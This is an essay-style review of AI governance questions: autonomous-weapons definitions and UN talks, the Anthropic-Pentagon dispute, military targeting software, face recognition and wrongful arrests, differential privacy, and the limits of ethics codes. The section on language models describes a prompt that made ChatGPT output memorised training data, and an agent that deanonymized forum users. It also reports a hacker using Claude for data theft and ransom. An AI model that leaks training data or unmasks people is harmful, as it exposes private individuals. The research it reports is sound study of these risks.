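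The British and Chinese definitions of autonomous weapons let both governments renounce such weapons without giving up anything in their arsenals, because no weapon in 2018 could do what either definition required.

The American directive has a subtler gap. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the army intends it to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A Harpy sent to hunt any enemy radar in a valley is therefore autonomous, but the same weapon sent against a particular battery arguably is not.

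In Geneva, the chair of the expert group closed most of that gap. According to the United Nations transcript of the session on 4 September 2026, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, whatever the designers intended. An operator may choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation, but if the weapon decides which members of a general class to hit, it counts as autonomous. On that reading the Harpy always counts, because it can search for a whole class of radars even when its owner wants to hit a single battery.

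A workable definition of autonomous weapons was possible, although it took more than a decade. But a definition based on capability covers many weapons, including old ones that several armies own. States are unlikely to ban everything it covers, so they still have to decide which uses to forbid.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Directive 3000.09 sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons but does not require a person to approve each target.

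Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, used her 2015 grant to work out what meaningful control would involve. With Richard Moyes of Article 36, she wrote a paper for the Geneva talks of April 2016. They concluded that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that its users need accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the result they want. Someone must also be able to intervene in time, and a person must be accountable afterwards.

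The commander with the drone could meet this standard without approving every dive. She would need to know how often the software mistakes civilian lorries for military ones, know what traffic to expect, and be able to recall the drone. If she did not know the error rate, she would not have meaningful control even if she approved each dive.

Negotiators later adopted similar ideas. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the expert group, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It recommended limits on target types, area, duration and the number of attacks, and said a weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly without human intervention. Other experts had proposed much the same, so the resemblance does not prove that the 2015 grant shaped the draft. It is still one of the clearest cases of research from the grants anticipating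 the terms of a negotiation.

States also partly agreed on who is responsible. The draft text says that people and states remain accountable because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and it calls for a responsible chain of command and investigations of possible violations. It does not say who is to blame when everybody acted reasonably. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a commander who trusted a well-tested drone that then hit a school bus would probably have committed no crime. Civil liability has a similar gap, but a family in a war zone is much less likely to get a foreign army into court.

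### The ban and how to enforce it

Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of July 2015 against "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They expected such weapons to be feasible within years and gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for people who match certain criteria. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, so the signatories feared they would become cheap and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions".

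The letter did not explain how to enforce the ban, and the agenda's question about enforcement remains the hardest of the set. An inspector can count drums of nerve agent, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software, which the owner can change in an afternoon. States could record who chose each target and show the records to investigators after an incident, but few would let an enemy see them. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the resulting deadlock, in which governments avoid limits that a less scrupulous opponent could exploit.

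The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites as a precedent the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before use of the weapons had spread. That ban has lasted without inspections, but armies gave up very little by accepting it. Anti-personnel landmines are a closer comparison, because soldiers find them useful. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty against them, and trade and use fell sharply. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. Stigma can evidently restrain armies for decades without verification, but perhaps not armies that expect an invasion.

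### The talks in Geneva

The diplomats who met in 2014 worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. After three years of informal meetings, they set up a group of government experts, which produced 11 guiding principles in 2019.

Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference in December 2021 would open negotiations on binding rules, but it agreed only to continue the discussions. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents.

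Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 it adopted a resolution, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, that expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General for a report. A year later it adopted another by 166 votes to 3. These resolutions are not binding, but Russia still objected. In the 2023 debate it argued that the aim was to undermine the expert group, which it called "the only and best forum", according to the United Nations record. The United States supported the first resolution but joined Russia in opposing a successor resolution in late 2025.

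Meanwhile the expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years working on a list of "elements" for a possible agreement. It adopted the list by consensus early on 5 September 2026, after a difficult final day. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in private. Each delegation had about 10 legal experts, and the changes came too fast for some smaller delegations to follow. The changes removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person check military targets identified by AI before an attack.

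Human Rights Watch (2026) lists other losses from the text, including references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The text still describes autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch considered that enough to start negotiations and counted 76 states that wanted them.

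The next review conference opened on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, and delegates continued informally (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Most states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, it said only that they would "elaborate" one, and it no longer mentioned prohibitions.

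Løvold works for Lex International, which funds work in favour of a treaty, but other accounts agree on the result. On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. According to Jurist, states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair defended the decision as a significant step forward, and the Red Cross regretted it.

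### What each side wants

Russia says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that it has heard no convincing argument for new restrictions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate adds that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. That position leaves outsiders with no common standard for judging a Russian drone.

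The United States also prefers voluntary norms. At the same meeting its delegate praised the new definition but said that experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply, and proposed exchanges of national practice. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The legal point has some merit, since states have not yet agreed when a software update requires a new legal review. But recent US conduct makes the request look like a way to delay. In June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published one, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

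Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion would not settle what the experts had left open. Panama doubted that repeating the same talks was worth the cost, and suggested at most five days of meetings if states chose to go ahead.

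In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict what the rest can target, and where and when they can be used. Unpredictability is central to its case because a user who does not know what a weapon will hit cannot apply the rules on distinction and proportionality. It also answers Russia's humanitarian argument by pointing out that civilians have fared no better in the most technologically advanced recent wars.

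Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, goes further by objecting to machines that target people even if they could do so lawfully. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and software may fail to recognise either condition, but the coalition's deeper objection is that no machine should decide to kill a person. The Red Cross shares that ethical concern. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), published on the Red Cross's law blog on 3 December, argues for returning to a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

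The supporters could also call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that Article 8 of the convention allows this if a majority of its parties, at least 65, agree. Of the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted in September, 70 were parties, enough to force a conference. But under the convention, states must adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the original treaty, by consensus, so Russia would probably claim a veto again. A separate treaty, like the one on landmines, would avoid the veto but would not bind Russia or the United States.

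### What armies have used

In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, and that they could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone in that mode, and the maker said that an operator must approve each attack. In May 2025, KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* cited data showing that Russia had deployed in Ukraine some 3,000 Veter drones, which can find and attack targets autonomously. In both cases, the drones' capabilities are easier to establish than how they were used. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon, according to Swissinfo.

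Radio jamming has driven much of the push towards autonomy in Ukraine. A piloted drone often loses its video link as it approaches the target, so manufacturers added software that takes over for the last few hundred metres. The pilot still chooses the target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous under the American directive. But after an update, a drone with a camera, a processor and software that recognises tanks could also search for them itself. Both armies have a strong reason to take that step, since jamming the link would not stop a drone that can operate without one.

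There is less evidence about the wider fears raised in the agenda. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries, which can fire automatically, mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The two countries were already fighting a war as allies, and no autonomous weapon is known to have started a war. In a RAND Corporation wargame published in 2020, however, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

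Unmanned aircraft can also help keep a crisis from escalating. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, while the shootdown had killed nobody. Armed groups and drug cartels have attacked people with cheap drones, as the open letter warned, but humans have piloted most of these drones.

### Machines that recommend targets

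Armies have adopted AI more readily to find targets than to attack them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

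If the officers' figures are right, around 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Yet Lavender would not be an autonomous weapon under any of the five definitions above, because it does not fire anything and an officer approves each strike.

SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, finds that policymakers previously concentrated on autonomous weapons but have paid increasing attention to military AI in general since 2023. Agreement has not become any easier. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a set of voluntary principles, and the United States and China did not. The United States had also voted against a UN resolution setting up a three-day meeting on military AI, after supporting a similar resolution in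 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats feared a first step towards global regulation.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over limits on autonomous weapons that diplomats had failed to agree on. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In late February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept that condition.

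Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused. He wrote that today's models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. The department replied that it had no plans for either of the forbidden uses, but objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. It is weaker where the law is unsettled, as it is for autonomous weapons.

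On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms that could let a foreign enemy into American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or department policy requires human control. That limit is weaker than Anthropic's because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target.

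Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the government's measures later that month because she thought they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under another statute while it considered the case. Those rulings, neither of them final, left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies.

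Meanwhile, American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran that began on 28 February. It ran inside Maven, a targeting system that grew out of the project Google employees protested against in 2018, where it helped sort intelligence and suggest targets. Anthropic's terms did not forbid this. The model was already helping people choose targets while Anthropic and the department argued over a use that the department said it did not plan.

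### A good question or the wrong ban

There is a strong case that the agenda asked the right question and that politics prevented an answer. Russell and colleagues were unsure whether a precise definition was possible, and 128 states have now accepted one. Most of them also wanted to negotiate binding rules but failed because a few governments could veto individual words. However, some states accepted the definition only because it committed them to nothing. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not lead to a treaty. Even without a veto, states would have needed a way to check compliance, which researchers have not found.

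Critics of the ban can reply that campaigners focused on the wrong kind of weapon, a quadcopter that hunts people by itself. Autonomy has mostly arrived in smaller steps, through software that steers a drone past a jammer or lists targets for an officer to approve. The 2015 letter exempted piloted weapons for which humans make all the targeting decisions, and humans officially made every decision about Lavender's list.

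That criticism applies more to the letter than to the agenda. Russell and colleagues also asked how to define meaningful human control and how to keep particular people responsible. Both questions apply directly to an officer who has 20 seconds for each name. Roff and Moyes gave an answer that armies could use. A ban in 2021 on weapons that choose their own targets would not have covered Lavender or Maven. The requirement for human review that American and Russian diplomats deleted in September 2026 applied much more closely to how armies now use AI.

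## Privacy when machines can interpret surveillance data

Lavender could rank people in Gaza because the Israeli army reportedly held surveillance data on most of them and had software to interpret it. Police forces, companies and civilian agencies elsewhere also hold far more data than their staff could read. Russell and colleagues asked how AI's ability to interpret data from surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails should "interact with the right to privacy", and how privacy risks would interact with cybersecurity and cyberwarfare. The Future of Life Institute added shopping habits to these data sources when it invited grant proposals.

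People who asked early on how machine interpretation of surveillance data would affect privacy were right to ask. A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of footage a day, and watching all of it would take 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Police therefore used to look at a few recordings after a serious crime and ignore the rest. Software can now search the whole archive for one face or number plate in minutes. The city can find out which clinic, mosque or union meeting somebody went to last spring without installing any new cameras.

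Laws that mainly restrict collection do not deal with this. The US Supreme Court recognised the problem in 2018, in Carpenter v. United States. Phone companies had lawfully collected records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been, but the court still required police to get a warrant for records covering a week or more, partly because such records let police retrace anyone's movements very cheaply. The subject was easy to pick in 2015, since Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American phone and internet surveillance only two years earlier.

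### Clearview AI

Wainer recounts in *Take It at Face Value* that The New York Times revealed Clearview AI's existence in January 2020. The company copies photographs from social media, news sites and other public pages, and has collected more than 60 billion images of faces, according to the National Law Review. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person get similar numbers. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software returns the closest matches.

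The pictures were already public, but an officer with a photograph of an unknown demonstrator could not have found her in her cousin's online wedding album without first knowing her name.

In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private American companies. Other plaintiffs sued under state laws, mainly an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting data on someone's face. Clearview could not afford ordinary damages, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the plaintiffs a 23 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. This gave the people whose privacy Clearview had allegedly violated a financial interest in its identifying more faces. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general objected to the settlement.

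An appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026, but for a different reason. The nationwide group and the residents of particular states were competing for the same money, and nobody had represented them separately (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, 2026). The judges did not object in principle to payment in shares, or to a deal that placed no new restrictions on Clearview, according to ISBA's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026).

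European regulators have fined Clearview more than €90 million in total, but it has no offices in the EU, which makes the fines hard to collect. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that British data protection law did not apply, but a higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling in October 2025 (Clifford Chance, *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring*, 2025). The higher tribunal found that Clearview's work relates to monitoring people's behaviour, and that serving foreign police forces does not exempt it from the law (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

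The case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026. Clearview denied that its technology monitors behaviour and argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That denial is harder to believe given a tool the company was testing in September. After matching a face, the tool automatically researches the person's background and associates, and can look for addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*).

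### Wrongful arrests

Even very accurate face recognition software produces false matches when it searches a large database. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search through 10 million driving licence photographs will then produce about 10 false matches, and if the culprit has no licence, every match is wrong. Showing one of those strangers to a witness is a poor check, because the software picked him for his resemblance to the culprit.

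American police have repeatedly made the mistake of treating facial recognition software's suggestions as facts. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) describes a Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests, in which one officer had called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Seven of the eight arrests were of Black people, and the software may be part of the reason. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST found that many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although the best programs showed much smaller differences.

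Maryland police jailed a woman for six months, though she had never been to the state. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counts her as the fourteenth known victim of a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man who told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In July 2025, US marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail and is suing Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

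Fourteen is small compared with the number of face searches police run, but it is surely an undercount, since police do not always tell defendants they used the software. The Maryland officers had not told the court they used it when they applied for a warrant.

The lawsuits are beginning to produce rules. Detroit paid one man $300,000 in 2024 and changed its police policy, and a Louisiana force agreed to pay another $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a case against a detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify a man as a cheque fraudster. The judge wrote that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over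 Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective's department already had a policy against relying on a match alone.

Careful use produces far fewer errors. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, looking for people on a list of wanted suspects. It made 962 arrests and counted 10 false alerts, though eight of those were for Black people. The list was short, and officers could check a person's identity on the spot before arresting anyone. But better accuracy doesn't protect the privacy of the millions of people the police scanned without suspecting them of anything.

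### Europe's limits and their exceptions

The EU AI Act deals with face recognition more directly than any American federal law:

| Use of AI | Rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Building a face database by indiscriminate copying from the internet or security cameras | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from faces or other bodily data | Ban, with an exception for some police work | 2 February 2025 |
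| Police identifying people live in public places | Ban, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Police identifying people later from recordings | Permission with safeguards | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |

Police may still scan faces live to find missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to stop a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start scanning first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

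The delayed safeguards for recordings address the American mistakes most directly. Two people will normally have to confirm a match, and police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the match alone. But police will not need special approval for a first search to identify a suspect if they have objective facts linking the person to the crime. Most of the wrongful arrests in the United States began with such a search.

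In March 2025, soon after the Act's limits took effect, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the Act allows live scanning. But the ban on live identification may not apply if police take photographs and search them a few days later.

### Joining up government records

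Governments can also use AI to combine records that different agencies collected for different purposes. Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 partly because people feared that computers would let the federal government compile a single file on every citizen. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data, saying this would expose waste and fraud. The next month Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir $30 million for a system to help it choose and track people for deportation. The Internal Revenue Service later gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people, and in November a federal judge suspended the arrangement, finding it probably unlawful.

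Cushing and Masnick describe a leaked document, published by 404 Media in July 2026, that lists the tools available across ICE, including apps that identify people by their faces and location data harvested from smartphones. Gathering all this about one suspect could once have taken an officer weeks, but software lets the agency do it for everyone in a neighbourhood and rank the results. Mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon, and much of their dispute was about data the government can already obtain lawfully.

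Criminals can also use AI to combine data, which bears on the agenda's question about cybersecurity. A thief with a million stolen files can have a model find the damaging ones instead of reading them all. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a hacker had used its Claude model to steal records from at least 17 organisations and to work out from their finances how much ransom to demand.

### What differential privacy protects

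One of the 2015 grants funded a study of how AI systems with different owners could work together, partly through algorithms that protect privacy. The Future of Life Institute lists two papers on differential privacy among the programme's results. One is about programs that learn by trial and error, such as one that chooses each patient's treatment based on earlier patients' results. Someone who watched its choices could sometimes work out an earlier patient's result.

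Removing names from data is not enough to prevent this. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed a stricter standard, which requires the results of a calculation to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. In symbols, a calculation *M* that involves some randomness is ε-differentially private if

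P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

for every two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and every set of results *S*. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much anyone can learn from including that person. At ε = 0 the results reveal nothing about anyone and are useless, and larger values give less privacy.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

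If 350 of the 1,000 people say yes, the researcher can still estimate the true share *p*. The expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, and setting this equal to 0.35 gives *p* = 20 per cent. But only about 43 per cent of those who said yes have taken drugs, so nobody can draw a firm conclusion about any one of them. The estimate is less accurate, though, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if everyone had answered truthfully. With a million people the margin would be only 0.2 points, which is why the method suits large organisations. The protection also weakens if the same person answers repeatedly. After five answers with fresh coins, the values of ε add up to 5.5 and the ratio rises to 243.

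Apple uses the technique to learn which emoji are popular without learning what any one customer typed. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, with a total ε of 19.61 for the figures used to draw electoral districts. That value allows a ratio of more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although the added noise gives more protection in practice. Alabama sued because it thought the noise made the figures too inaccurate, and lost.

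Google applied differential privacy to a language model, VaultGemma, in September 2025, with an ε of no more than 2 for each passage of training text. Tests showed no sign that the model had memorised any of these passages, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy, however, does little against conclusions drawn from text people have published, because it only hides whether a person's data went into a calculation. A model that has learned from millions of strangers how people in Melbourne write can tell that a writer is from there, even if that writer's words were never in its training data. The technique is no use against face recognition either, because a face search is meant to pick out one person.

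### What language models remember and infer

The 2015 question closely fits the disputes over cameras and government files. But it is worded as if someone with access to surveillance equipment has to collect the data and then use AI to interpret it, and language models have made that unnecessary.

Some personal data ends up inside the models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then checked the 1,800 samples that seemed most likely to be memorised. Of these, 604 contained passages copied from the training data, and dozens of those included people's names or contact details. Three years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others asked ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever. After a while it began producing training text instead, and about $200 of queries yielded more than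 10,000 memorised passages. OpenAI blocked the prompt, but this did not remove the data from the model.

Inference is a more serious problem because it does not depend on what a model has memorised. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues, tested whether models could infer facts such as home city, age, sex and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. One comment, for example, mentioned a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers had no official records to check against, so they counted a guess as right if it agreed with people who had studied the same profiles carefully. The model was about 100 times cheaper than those people. A commercial anonymising tool lowered the model's accuracy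 but did not prevent the guesses.

Models can also work out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues removed the obvious identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, then gave the profiles to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly identified about two-thirds of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. These users had revealed their identities somewhere online, which made them easier to find than people who had taken care not to. If the same rates held for 10,000 anonymous critics of a government, the agent could identify about 6,700 of them and would wrongly name roughly 740 other people.

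Unmasking a pseudonymous writer used to take too much work, as did watching all the surveillance footage, and this protected people's privacy. Privacy law offers little help, since the writers published their comments themselves and a stranger may run the analysis that identifies them on a personal laptop.

### Conversations with chatbots

People also tell chatbots things they would not post anywhere. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These users typed this in voluntarily, and the surveillance cameras and phone taps of 2015 collected nothing similar on that scale.

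Courts can demand these records. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might contain evidence. The order covered most users, none of whom were parties to the case, and lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Confidentiality rules restrict who may read them, but the Reddit and Hacker News experiments suggest that removing names and addresses would not be enough to keep the users anonymous.

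In February 2026 a New York judge, Jed Rakoff, let prosecutors use documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude. Conversations with a lawyer would have been privileged, so courts could not normally demand them, but Claude is not a lawyer and its privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities.

Sam Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve a privilege like the one for conversations with doctors or lawyers. A good reason for this is that people who fear exposure may not ask for help. But OpenAI is a defendant in lawsuits over what ChatGPT told suicidal users, and the conversations are the main evidence. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, but other families may have to get them from the company. Legislators could give the privilege to the user instead of the company, as the law usually does for patients. A family acting for a user who has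 died could then still have the conversations read in court.

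## What AI researchers owe the public

Under their last heading on law and ethics, Russell and colleagues asked what role computer scientists should play "in the law and ethics of AI development and use". Patients confide in doctors partly because a doctor who betrays a confidence can lose the right to practise, but no such rule covers the people who build chatbots.

The question is so broad that almost any involvement would count as an answer, so it is fairer to judge the answers people had in mind in 2015. The agenda's examples were expert panels, a standing committee, a long-term study and a British research council's principles for robotics. Computer scientists gave advice in all of them, and none involved refusing work or reporting an employer.

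### A code on the medical model

The only grant for professional ethics, $125,000, went to the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who worked with the philosophers Peter Millican and Paula Boddington. Medical researchers routinely consider ethics when they plan a study, and the three hoped to lay the basis for a similar code of ethics for AI research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* (2023). They chose medical AI, self-driving cars and trading programs as test cases.

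The main result was Boddington's 2017 book, *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which examines why such a code is hard to write. Professional codes assume that professionals control what they make. Boddington told Davey (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, that an engineer whose building collapses can't plead that she didn't know it would fall. But the developer of a program that learns can often honestly say she didn't know it would go wrong. Boddington's fallback was that developers who cannot guarantee control should at least tell people what they know, what they don't know and what the risks are. In *The ethical challenges of artificial intelligence*, Boddington points out another obstacle, which is that anyone can build AI without professional accreditation.

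Meanwhile the Future of Life Institute produced its own principles. Before a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, its staff collected proposals from existing reports and surveyed the participants. Small groups revised the list at the meeting, and a final vote kept the 23 principles with at least 90 per cent support, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). One is that if an AI system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why". Another is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

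A 90 per cent threshold favours statements that hardly anyone would oppose, and developers can rarely apply such statements directly to their work. The University of Oxford's *Events and News* records that Boddington's project was not represented at the meeting. She called the principles laudable but added that "there's no point in aspirational statements that can't be translated into concrete steps".

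The Future of Life Institute lists 5,720 signatories for the Asilomar AI Principles, compared with more than 34,000 for the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that imposed no duties on anyone, and in 2023 some members proposed another such resolution supporting them as "guiding values" (California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023)).

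### Why doctors obey their codes

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to try an untested drug on patients without telling them. An ethics committee has to approve the study first, and it would refuse. If she goes ahead anyway, a medical board can take away her licence and the patients can sue her. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, looked for equivalents in AI development and found few:

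| What binds a doctor | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| A licence that a board can withdraw | Membership of a professional society, which nobody needs in order to work |
| A duty to put the patient first | A duty to the employer, whose managers answer to shareholders |
| Ethics committees | University boards for experiments on people, but usually no review for training on public data |
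| Malpractice suits | Lawsuits over products, mostly against the company |

The American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847, but Congress did not pass the National Research Act, which led to compulsory review boards, until 1974. It acted after the public learned that government researchers in Tuskegee had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A code copied from medicine without the statutes would lack much of what makes doctors obey theirs.

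The evidence suggests that codes of ethics do little on their own. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. In a 2018 experiment, the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police face recognition. European lawmakers have since imposed requirements on companies and their products instead of licensing individual developers.

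### Impact statements and ethics flags

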